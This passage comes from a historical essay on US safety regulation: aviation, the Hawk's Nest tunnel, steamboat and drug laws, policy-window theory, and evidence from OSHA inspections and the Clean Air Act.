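Funding rose quickly after the crash. Before it, the Secretary of Commerce had thought $5 million a year enough to modernize the airways. Funding more than tripled the year after the crash and reached 25 times the original figure the year after that. Creating a new agency took longer. Curtis recommended one in May 1957, but Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma did not introduce the bill to create it until a year later. By then three more midair collisions, the last a day earlier, had killed 61 people. Eisenhower urged Congress to act quickly in a June 13 message, quoted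 in FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, 1958.

The Grand Canyon crash, usually credited with producing the Federal Aviation Agency, was therefore only one step in a longer sequence. The plan for the agency came from a study that began before the crash, and the bill creating it came after three more crashes. Airlines had little reason to object, because the faster planes they were ordering would be hard to use with an air traffic control system from the 1930s. Boeing alone had more than $500 million in advance orders for its first jet airliner. Much of the earlier resistance had come from inside the government, where the Commerce Department wanted to save money and the armed forces preferred their own navigation equipment.

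### Hawk's Nest

In 1930 and 1931, workers, most of them Black migrants, dug a tunnel near Gauley Bridge, West Virginia, to carry river water to a hydroelectric plant. The rock was very rich in silica, a mineral whose dust causes silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. Drilling with water would have kept the dust down, but *Silicosis history* (Kurt Kayserili and Akgün, 2026) cites contemporary accounts that crews used water mainly when they expected inspectors. Chronic silicosis takes ten years or more to develop, but exposure this heavy can cause a fatal form within weeks to a few years.

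Nobody knows how many died. The company admitted 109 deaths, a congressional hearing in 1936 put the number at 476, and the epidemiologist Martin Cherniack estimated in 1986 that it might be as high as 764. A federal study in 2002 found nearly 1,000, according to e-WV. If Cherniack's high figure is right, the tunnel killed about twice as many people as the Monongah explosion.

The victims got little from the courts. They and their families filed 538 lawsuits, which ended in a $200,000 settlement, with individual awards of $30 to $1,600. The largest trial ended in a hung jury, and there was evidence of jury tampering.

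They did not get a federal safety law either. The hearing came about five years after the digging, and people still disputed the cause of death. Officials of the contractor, Rinehart & Dennis, blamed an epidemic of pneumonia. Time's *Medicine* quotes the trade journal Engineering News-Record calling the uproar "fantastic bunk," although the journal wanted an authoritative study of silicosis. Montgomery News' *Doctor Denies So Many Deaths from Silicosis* (1936) reports that Emery Hayhurst, the Ohio health official who had also advised Ethyl, doubted that silicosis had directly caused more than 200 deaths.

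The victims' supporters were asking for an investigation with power to summon witnesses from across the country, and had no safety bill ready. On April 1, 1936, Representative Griswold reminded colleagues that the resolution was still waiting in the Rules Committee (*House of Representatives Subcommittee Report*, Congressional Record, 1936). Seven weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carter v. Carter Coal* that Congress could not regulate labor conditions in coal mines, which would have made a federal rule for tunnels hard to defend.

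The deaths did have some effect. Frances Perkins's Labor Department campaigned against dust, and workers' compensation laws came to recognize silicosis. The National Park Service's *The Hawk's Nest Tunnel Disaster* notes, however, that these laws did not protect the tunnel workers. Federal exposure limits came later and tightened over decades, and in 2016 OSHA set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter.

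### Laws that came before a disaster

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots, certify aircraft and make air traffic rules. Much of the pressure for it came from the people it would regulate. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* says commercial interests pushed for federal safety standards because they feared chaos in the sky. Airlines faced a skeptical public and could not get liability insurance. A 1925 law had just opened the airmail routes to private contractors, which drew large investors into the business. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* considers that not quite accurate, since manufacturers distrusted one another and often could not agree on common action.

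Accidents still played a part. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, after a Navy seaplane had gone missing on a flight to Hawaii. General Billy Mitchell publicly blamed the government's neglect of aviation, and his allies in Congress wanted a single department for all flying, military and civil. To head that off, President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month. It recommended keeping military and civil aviation apart and putting the civil side under the Commerce Department. Several earlier aviation bills had failed, but a bill along these lines became law within six months. The loss of the *Shenandoah* was a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem, even though the problem Congress then solved had little to do with airships.

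The US began regulating nuclear power before the industry existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put reactors and their fuel under government ownership and created the Atomic Energy Commission to run them. The 1954 act let private companies build reactors, but only with a license from the commission. Unlike Ethyl, which could start selling leaded gasoline without asking anyone, a utility needed the government's agreement to obtain uranium fuel legally. In 1957 Congress also limited the companies' liability for accidents, because private insurers would not cover the full risk.

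Atomic bombs had killed huge numbers of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so legislators already knew what nuclear energy could do. But Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against concluding that the shock of the bombings simply led to controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not open until 1957. When Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, he was also trying to promote civilian nuclear power and draw attention away from weapons. The American commission also regulated selectively, licensing reactors in advance but leaving the uranium mines to other agencies.

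Biologists called for limits on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms, before anyone had fallen ill from it. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. They worried because the bacteria they used were relatives of those that live in the human gut.

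About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biology, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. The guidelines banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. The riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants.

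NIH could move quickly because it already funded most of the research and the scientists who best understood the danger had raised it themselves. But its guidelines did not bind private companies. Bills that would have covered those companies failed in Congress in 1977 and 1978, partly because many biologists lobbied against them. By then the dangers seemed less likely, and NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978.

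Airlines needed mail contracts from the government, utilities needed uranium, and biologists needed grants, so officials had leverage over them before anyone was hurt. Factory owners in 1870 and Ethyl in 1923 needed nothing comparable from Washington.

### The Red Flag Act

Early regulation can also become outdated. The standard example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, usually called the Red Flag Act. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The rules made some sense for the vehicles of the time, which were steam traction engines of up to 14 tons that damaged roads, frightened horses and had already been involved in fatal accidents.

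Parliament made the flag optional in 1878, but somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle. The act did not distinguish heavy engines from light ones, so gasoline cars came under the same rules when they arrived. In 1895 a court fined John Henry Knight, who had built one of Britain's first cars, for driving it without a walking attendant. The next year Parliament exempted light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles per hour.

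There is only thin evidence that the act caused Britain's late start in carmaking, though many writers blame it and some speak of three lost decades. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, so the act can have held back gasoline cars for ten years at most. It probably caused some delay, since France had a lead by 1896 and a British buyer before then would have had little use for a car that could legally go no faster than a pedestrian. A lasting effect is harder to show. By 1913 Britain was probably making more cars than Germany, where the car was invented and which had no comparable national law. In *The Motor Industry in Britain to 1914* (1962), the economic historian S. B. Saul blamed much of the industry's weakness on its engineers, who cared more about designing cars than about producing them cheaply.

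The act may have done more damage to light steam carriages in the 1860s and 1870s, which inventors might have developed further under looser rules. But railways and high road tolls had already hurt steam carriages in the 1830s, and nobody knows how many more vehicles inventors would have built without the act. The case clearly shows that a technical limit written into a statute can be slow to change. Parliament took 31 years to free light vehicles from a rule written for heavy ones, while NIH started loosening its DNA guidelines after two years.

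### Disasters that nobody remembers

A historian who starts from famous safety laws and looks backward will usually find a disaster. This method has a selection error because it leaves out the disasters that led to no law.

Studying only the safety laws that passed cannot show how often disasters lead to laws, or how much a disaster raises the chance of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone follows 100 industries for ten years each, which gives 1,000 industry-years. Disasters strike in 100 of them, and strong laws follow in 10 of those. Another 5 strong laws pass in the 900 industry-years without a disaster. Two-thirds of the 15 laws followed a disaster, which suggests that disasters produce regulation, but 90 of the 100 disasters led to no strong law. A disaster in this example still makes a law 18 times as likely, raising the chance from about 0.6% to 10%.

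Frequent accidents also make it hard to tell whether disasters led to coal mining laws. Hundreds of American mine accidents since 1900 have each killed at least five people, so a law passed at almost any time before 1970 would have followed one fairly closely, even if the accident had no influence. The same is true of steamboats, whose boilers exploded for decades before Congress passed an effective law. Nor can the cases in this section show how often disasters lead to strong laws, because they are all well known and may not be typical. They can show that disasters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong law, and they suggest what else mattered.

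### Policy windows

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of this, based on 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transportation policy. He described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials notice problems, through statistics or a crisis. Specialists develop proposals, often for years and without any particular crisis in mind. Elections and shifts in the national mood change the politics. When all three line up, a policy window opens, and a law that seemed hopeless can pass quickly.

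Policy windows close quickly, because attention moves elsewhere or officials feel that they have dealt with the problem by doing something small. There is seldom time to work out a new policy, so advocates who already have one look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon also thought a crisis rarely puts an issue on the agenda by itself. It needs to confirm an existing worry or be one of a series, as the air collisions of 1955 to 1958 were.

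Kingdon's account fits Farmington well. The problem was on television, the proposal had been in Congress ten weeks earlier, and both parties were competing for workers' votes. The account is less useful for prediction because he gives no way to measure beforehand whether a window is open.

Thomas Birkland made part of the theory easier to test in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at about the same time. He avoided the selection error by starting from the events instead of the laws. He measured how much attention Congress and the press gave to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents after they happened, and recorded who testified at hearings.

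The response to a disaster depended heavily on who was organized. A community of scientists and engineers had proposals for reducing earthquake damage, and they used each new earthquake to promote them. No equally active community worked on hurricanes, so hearings after hurricanes dealt more with relief for the victims. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill liability for well over a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. The spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

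Farmington and the Grand Canyon collision clearly fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Hawk's Nest hardly does, because the deaths were spread over several years and many of the men had left the area by the time they died. Donora's smog was sudden enough, but the country began with research and introduced rules later.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries. It finds that the same kind of shock can lead to stricter rules, a reorganized agency or very little change. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided within months to close all its reactors, while France kept nuclear power as its main source of electricity. Existing institutions and earlier political fights explain much of the variation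 between countries. The book also finds advantages in having disasters investigated by permanent bodies, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American plane crashes, rather than by commissions that governments assemble in a hurry.

### When a disaster leads to law

An existing proposal helped in both successful cases. It also helped after the drug poisonings of 1937, because a stronger drug bill had been in Congress since 1933. This makes sense if attention fades within months and a serious bill takes longer to write. But mining shows that a proposal is not enough. Johnson's bill died before the Farmington disaster, and Truman got a weak law even though he had both a proposal and the deaths at West Frankfort. The proposals that are ready also affect what Congress passes. After Monongah, the most readily available idea was a research bureau.

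An identifiable culprit seems to matter less than one might expect. At Hawk's Nest, everyone knew which companies had dug the tunnel, and hundreds of people sued them. At Farmington, by contrast, investigators never determined what caused the explosion, but people could identify a failure of government, because federal law did not let inspectors do much about known dangers. Similarly, both crews in the Grand Canyon collision were experienced and had followed the rules, so it was hard to blame the pilots and leave the rules alone.

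How well the victims were organized is a better explanation. The Farmington widows and the striking miners lived in the same few counties and could keep up the pressure for a year. The tunnel workers were poor, mostly Black and often far from home, and many of them could not vote in the South of the 1930s. But the miners' union was also powerful in 1952 and did not get a strong law. By 1969 Congress was more open to regulation, and miners were willing to strike over the legislation itself.

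Finally, it helps when the industry is divided or wants the law. Airlines needed better traffic control in the 1950s, as they had needed licensing in the 1920s. In coal, the owners of small mines fought the 1969 act harder than the big companies did. Tunnel contractors had no such reason to break with their industry in 1936, when even their trade press was defending them.

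## Why were the first safety laws weak, and how were they strengthened?

Congress needed three laws to regulate steamboats effectively (in 1838, 1852 and 1871) and three to regulate medicines (in 1906, 1938 and 1962). The first law in each case relied mostly on punishing people after something went wrong. The later laws made companies satisfy a government expert before they could carry passengers or sell a new drug.

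### The steamboat act of 1838

Steamboats on the western rivers used high-pressure boilers, which could burst if the iron was weak or the water ran low. An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water broke down into explosive gas. But according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), only 500 separate copies of the report were printed, and few people who worked on the rivers knew of it.

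The Senate passed a safety bill early in 1838, and the House acted after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati that April. The death toll is usually given as about 150. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* estimates that more than 300 people were aboard and that 117 survived, which would make the toll closer to 200.

The U.S. *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboat owners to get an inspector's certificate every year for the hull and every six months for the boilers. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid them $5 for each inspection. The inspectors had to state whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use," a phrase the act did not define. Otherwise, Congress relied on the courts. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labor. In a lawsuit over an explosion,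 the owner had to prove that nobody had been negligent.

*Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains why this failed, drawing on an 1848 survey of customs officials and others by Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people applying to be inspectors. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain with a bad boiler could choose an inspector who knew only about hulls. He could also go to a more lenient inspector in another district. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for simple carelessness. In the act's first ten years there were 18 federal prosecutions and nine convictions, and six of the nine offenders escaped some or all of their penalty.

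*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that applies this history to a California AI bill, attributes much of the act's weakness to its vagueness. Vague duties were a problem, but some of the specific rules were worse. One required iron rods or chains for steering instead of rope, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. Another required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, and Burke heard that this could set off an explosion. No agency had the power to correct such mistakes, so Congress had to pass another law each time.

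### Pressure tests and licensed engineers

On July 28, 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River after racing another steamboat. At least 70 people died. The boat had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress passed its second steamboat act 33 days later, though Mashaw notes that a Senate committee had already recommended many of the act's technical rules in 1840.

In the new act, Congress required a yearly pressure test. Inspectors filled each boiler with cold water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler meant to run at 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165. Water hardly expands when its container cracks, so a weak boiler would leak during the test instead of exploding. Engineers and pilots needed a yearly license, which inspectors could revoke for negligence. Inspectors could also put one of the safety valves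 out of the crew's reach.

The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, chosen for their experience with steam, who met at least once a year to write rules. Local inspectors now drew a government salary instead of collecting fees from owners. If a boat failed inspection in one district, the owner had to fix the fault before any other district could approve the boat. Mashaw compares this board with OSHA and the EPA because it could make rules, issue licenses, and hear cases.

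The 1852 act also moved the burden of proof earlier by requiring owners to satisfy inspectors before a boat could carry passengers. According to Langlois and colleagues, Congress agreed to the owners' request to drop the rule that an explosion counted as evidence of negligence. Few victims had sued under that rule, so the owners gave up far more than they gained. The certificate worked much like premarket approval, except that inspectors approved individual boats rather than a new type of product.

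### Did the 1852 act save lives?

In its first annual report, the board found that explosions had fallen to a fifth of their earlier rate and were killing 75% fewer people. It declined to say whether the law or luck was responsible. Langlois and colleagues have better figures for the western rivers, adjusted for the rapid growth in travel. The table averages their yearly rates.

| Period | Law in force | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
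|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None until late 1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–52 | 1838 act | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–60 | 1852 act | 2 | 28 |

Both rates fell by roughly 70% or more from each period to the next, so the table doesn't show whether the 1852 act worked better than the 1838 act. Boilers had also been getting safer since the 1820s as builders and crews gained experience. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues find no effect from the 1838 act and a large one from the 1852 act. They estimate that without the second act, the explosion rate would have been more than four times higher in 1853 but only 1.7 times higher by 1860, which suggests that some of the improvement would have come later anyway. The 1853 estimate may overstate the law's effect, because a new pump that kept boilers full while a boat was stopped had spread just before 1852.

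### The *Sultana* and the act of 1871

The 1852 act covered only passenger steamers and left ferries, tugs and freight boats under the 1838 rules. In its first report, the board asked Congress to close this gap, and in 1856 it drafted a 28-section bill. Congress had passed none of it by 1860.

On April 27, 1865, the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. Probably more than 1,700 died, making it the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. The crew had talked a boilermaker into patching a boiler that he thought needed more extensive repairs, and the boat was carrying several times as many passengers as it was meant to hold. The 1852 act already prohibited unsafe boilers and penalized owners who exceeded the passenger limit in a boat's certificate, so stricter wording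 would have done little about either problem.

The 1871 act created a central Steamboat Inspection Service and extended licensing to captains and chief mates. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* argues that the earlier laws had lacked a central authority. This is truer of the 1838 law than of the 1852 law, under which the board of nine had already written national rules and supervised the local inspectors. But the board met only occasionally, and no member was in charge of the others.

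### The drug law of 1906

Congress first required a kind of premarket approval for vaccines and similar products. After a contaminated diphtheria treatment killed 13 children in St. Louis, it passed the Biologics Act of 1902, the first entry in *History of Federal Regulation*'s list of major drug laws. The act required makers of these products to obtain a federal license and accept inspections.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels on medicines and required labels to name any of 11 dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine. A company could still sell a new drug without testing it. To remove a drug from sale, the government had to prove in court that it was adulterated or falsely labeled.

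The courts then narrowed the law. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court ruled that it covered false statements about a drug's contents but not about what the drug could cure. The defendant had been selling a worthless cancer treatment. Congress banned false claims of a cure the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, so a seller who believed in a useless medicine could not be convicted. In a 1914 case about bleached flour, the Court ruled that the government had to show that an added substance might make the food harmful.

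### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug, sold as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

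It was legal to sell an untested poison as medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution," the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Roosevelt signed in June 1938, required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, even if it could not show that the drug was dangerous. But if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling. Drugs already on the market did not need an application. The law also let the government take action against false claims of a cure without having to prove fraud.

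### Did the deaths cause the 1938 law?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the 1938 act to examine what it calls the tragedy narrative of regulation, the familiar idea that disasters produce safety laws.

The 1938 act only partly fits that story, because the administration had proposed the bill in 1933, four years before the elixir went on sale. FDA's *Part II* lists what reformers wanted by 1933, including a ban on false claims for drugs, power to inspect factories, and control over cosmetics, medical devices and advertising. Makers of patent medicines and newspapers that depended on their advertising fought the bill, but the Senate passed versions of it in 1935 and March 1937, several months before the first deaths.

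Accounts differ on how close the bill was to becoming law. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that most of the disputes were over by 1937 and that the deaths "hastened" a stalled bill. USP, which sets quality standards for medicines, describes a deadlock that lasted until the scandal. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, finds it hard to say when, or even whether, the act would have passed without public support. Part of the remaining dispute was over advertising, which Congress settled in March 1938 by assigning the regulation of advertising to a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission.

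The deaths had a clearer effect on what the law contained. The 1933 bill did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In November 1937 the Senate asked the Agriculture Department, which then included the FDA, for a full account of the poisonings. The department's report recommended licensing new drugs, and Congress added a version of that recommendation to the bill. According to the advocacy group ACSH, mothers of the victims wrote to Roosevelt and women's organizations campaigned for the strongest possible law. Without the poisonings, Congress might well have passed a food and drug act within a few years, but the act probably would not have required evidence of safety before sale.

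FDA officials helped shape the lesson Congress drew from the deaths by presenting them as the result of a gap in the law, rather than blaming one careless company. This explanation was accurate and also suited the agency. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, credits him with documenting how its staff used such opportunities to gain more power.

### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

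A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused missing or shortened limbs and other defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States.

Frances Kelsey, a new medical reviewer at the FDA, judged the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more before the 60 days ran out. She was worried about reports of nerve damage in adults, and nobody yet knew about the birth defects. The drug left the German market in November 1961, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. But the 1938 act put few limits on experimental use, and the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors. At least 17 American children had defects caused by the drug.

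Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug prices in 1959. A Senate committee had just removed the main provisions of his drug bill when the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress revived the bill and passed it that October. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to provide "substantial evidence," including well-controlled studies, that it worked. The FDA had to approve each drug before sale, so a company could no longer start selling one because the agency had missed a deadline. Drugs approved since 1938 also had to be shown to work, and the FDA had outside experts review more than 3,000 of them.

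*Dying for Regulatory Reform*, from CEI, a think tank that favors deregulation, calls laws of this kind exaggerated responses to health crises. The effectiveness rule indeed had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The rule came out of Kefauver's hearings, and critics have long argued that it delayed useful medicines. But the case for positive approval was much stronger, since a less stubborn reviewer than Kelsey could have allowed thalidomide onto the market by letting the 60 days pass.

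### How the burden of proof moved

The table shows what each law required before a boat could sail or a new drug go on sale, and what happened if the evidence was inconclusive.

| Law | What the company had to show first | If the evidence was inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | An inspector's opinion that the boat was sound | The owner could look for another inspector |
| Steamboats, 1852 and 1871 | A passed pressure test, safety equipment and a licensed crew | The boat could not carry passengers |
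| Drugs, 1906 | Nothing | The drug stayed on sale |
| Drugs, 1938 | Evidence of safety | The FDA could refuse the drug, but had to act in time |
| Drugs, 1962 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | The drug stayed off the market |

Under the 1906 act, the government needed proof to stop a sale, so a company could keep selling a drug until the government acted. The 1938 act made companies supply proof that a new drug was safe, but they could still start selling it if the FDA didn't object in time. The 1962 amendments ended this by requiring FDA approval before a new drug could be sold.

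### Why Congress accepted the gaps

Congress often did not know what to require when it wrote the first safety laws. In 1832, a House committee considering a steamboat bill doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how boilers should be built. Engineers had little formal training, and Congress had barred people with an interest in making boilers from inspecting them, which excluded many people who understood boilers. The Franklin Institute's findings spread more widely only after Burke's office reprinted long extracts in 1849, in an edition of 10,000 copies.

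In 1906 medicine had no generally accepted method for proving that a drug worked. Carefully controlled trials became common only after the Second World War, so the 1962 standard would have been very hard to meet. In the *Johnson* case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes doubted that Congress had meant to settle questions on which medical opinion differed so widely. But these difficulties do not excuse the lack of any safety test, because a chemist could have fed Massengill's solvent to a few animals in 1906 as easily as in 1937.

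Weak laws were also cheap and easier to pass. The 1838 act needed no new agency because judges appointed the inspectors and steamboat owners paid them. Owners appealed to property rights to oppose regulation, although Mashaw finds that the Constitution played little part in the debates of 1838 and 1852. The 1906 act came from a mixed coalition. Law and Libecap conclude in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* that consumers wanted reliable products, some producers wanted to handicap their competitors, and journalists and officials influenced the timing. These groups could all support honest labels without agreeing on how to judge a medicine.

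Some reformers also expected too much from disclosure. According to Junod, Harvey Wiley, the chief federal chemist behind the 1906 act, imagined that his chemists would find violations and explain them to the offenders, who would then comply.

### Does a weak law help or delay a stronger one?

A weak first law can build the staff and knowledge needed for a better one, as happened in drug regulation. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the elixir, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency had also spent three decades learning which cases it could not win, so its officials knew what to ask for in 1933. Kelsey could hold up thalidomide only because of the 1938 act. *Good Rules*, by Demos, an advocacy group that favors regulation, adds that success in one industry encouraged rules in another, and cites meat inspection as a model for drug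 regulation.

The inspectors under the 1838 steamboat act worked part-time for fees, and no office had the job of collecting their results. The knowledge behind the 1852 act came mainly from the Franklin Institute and the Patent Office rather than from these inspectors. A weak law therefore seems to help later reform only if it creates a permanent staff who record what goes wrong.

A weak law can also satisfy the demand for action without making people much safer. Drug makers labeled their products "guaranteed" under the 1906 drug law, which buyers could easily mistake for government approval. Officials eventually stopped the practice. After Congress created a mining research bureau, coal miners waited another 59 years for a law with full enforcement powers.

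Nobody can know whether Congress would have passed stronger laws if it had rejected the weak ones. In 1838 and 1906, the likely alternative was no law for a while. Steamboat bills had failed repeatedly since 1824, and more than a hundred food and drug bills had failed since 1879. The argument that weak laws delayed stronger ones is more convincing for the years after a first law passed. Congress ignored the steamboat board's requests from 1853 until the Civil War, and it left the drug bill unfinished from 1933 until the elixir deaths, even though its own experts had told it what the existing laws lacked.

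## Did the regulators reduce harm, and at what cost?

Workplace inspections prevent a modest share of injuries, according to experiments with randomly chosen workplaces. The benefits of cleaner air have probably been much larger than the cost. The record on medicines is more mixed, because the 1962 drug law seems to have kept some useful drugs off the market along with useless ones.

### Deaths at work before and after 1970

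According to OSHA, deaths at work fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to about 15 a day in 2023, even though employment roughly doubled. But the death rate was already falling in the 1960s, before OSHA existed. Since then, many jobs have moved from factories to offices, and emergency medicine has improved. The rate would probably have kept falling without OSHA, and national totals can't show how much of the decline OSHA caused.

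Comparing inspected workplaces with others can also mislead, as Levine explained to a House subcommittee (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). Inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt, so the places they visit have more injuries than average. Injury counts at those places then tend to fall even if the inspection has no effect. Suppose a warehouse averages four injuries a year but has nine in an unlucky year, which brings an inspector. If it has four the next year, the inspection seems to have prevented five injuries even if it did nothing.

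Inspections can also make injuries appear to rise, because inspectors tell firms to keep better records. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor recordkeeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Three studies published between 1979 and 1991 found no effect from inspections. Most later studies found some effect, but none had used random assignment.

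### Inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's state safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), writing in *Science*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not picked. Each pair came from the same industry and region and had a similar number of employees. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which inspections were less likely to distort than the firms' own safety logs.

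Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

The researchers found no sign of harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Inspections probably didn't reduce employment by more than about half a percent, but the sales figures varied so much that an 8% drop in sales can't be ruled out.

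The study covered single-site firms with at least 10 employees in one state. It measured the effect of one more visit under existing rules, so it left out any precautions firms take because they fear a visit, and what those precautions cost.

A larger federal experiment found a smaller effect. OSHA kept lists of workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, an inspection led to 4% fewer injuries that caused days off work. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

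Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated that the same program reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 per inspection over five years. Part of the difference arises because some workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected later, which makes a simple comparison understate the effect. By the fourth year after the lottery, 28% of those workplaces had been inspected, against 78% of those selected, according to the paper's online appendix. Correcting for this takes extra assumptions, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 9%, or a little outside that range.

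Even by the lower estimate, inspections are good value for the government. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

OSHA could also prevent more injuries with the same budget. It tends to inspect workplaces with bad past records. Johnson and colleagues estimate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to predict where inspections would help most. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they estimate that this would have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

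Publicity may be an even cheaper way to improve compliance. From 2009, OSHA used a cutoff to decide which serious violators to name in press releases. *Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff to estimate that one press release improved compliance at other facilities by the same amount as 210 inspections.

### The Clean Air Act, 1970–1990

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to calculate the benefits and costs of the Clean Air Act. The agency's *Retrospective Study*, sent to Congress in 1997, compares what happened from 1970 to 1990 with a computer model of the same years without the act's controls. In the model, 205,000 more Americans died early in 1990.

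The EPA valued each avoided death at $4.8 million in 1990 dollars. This figure is the average of 26 estimates, most of them from studies of how much extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each get $480 a year for accepting an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $4.8 million for one expected death. The EPA's central estimate of the benefits over the two decades was about $22 trillion, against costs of about $0.5 trillion. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, cites this as a return of 40 to 1.

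Many of the people saved were old, and workers' pay may be a poor guide to what a few more years of life are worth to them. The EPA also tried valuing years of life instead of lives, which cut the benefit from avoiding deaths from fine particles by nearly half. *The Environmental Propaganda Agency*, a hostile critique, argues that the Department of Transportation spends at most $2.7 million to save a life, so the same money could save almost twice as many people on the roads. This is a fair argument about priorities, but it does not show that clean air cost more than it was worth.

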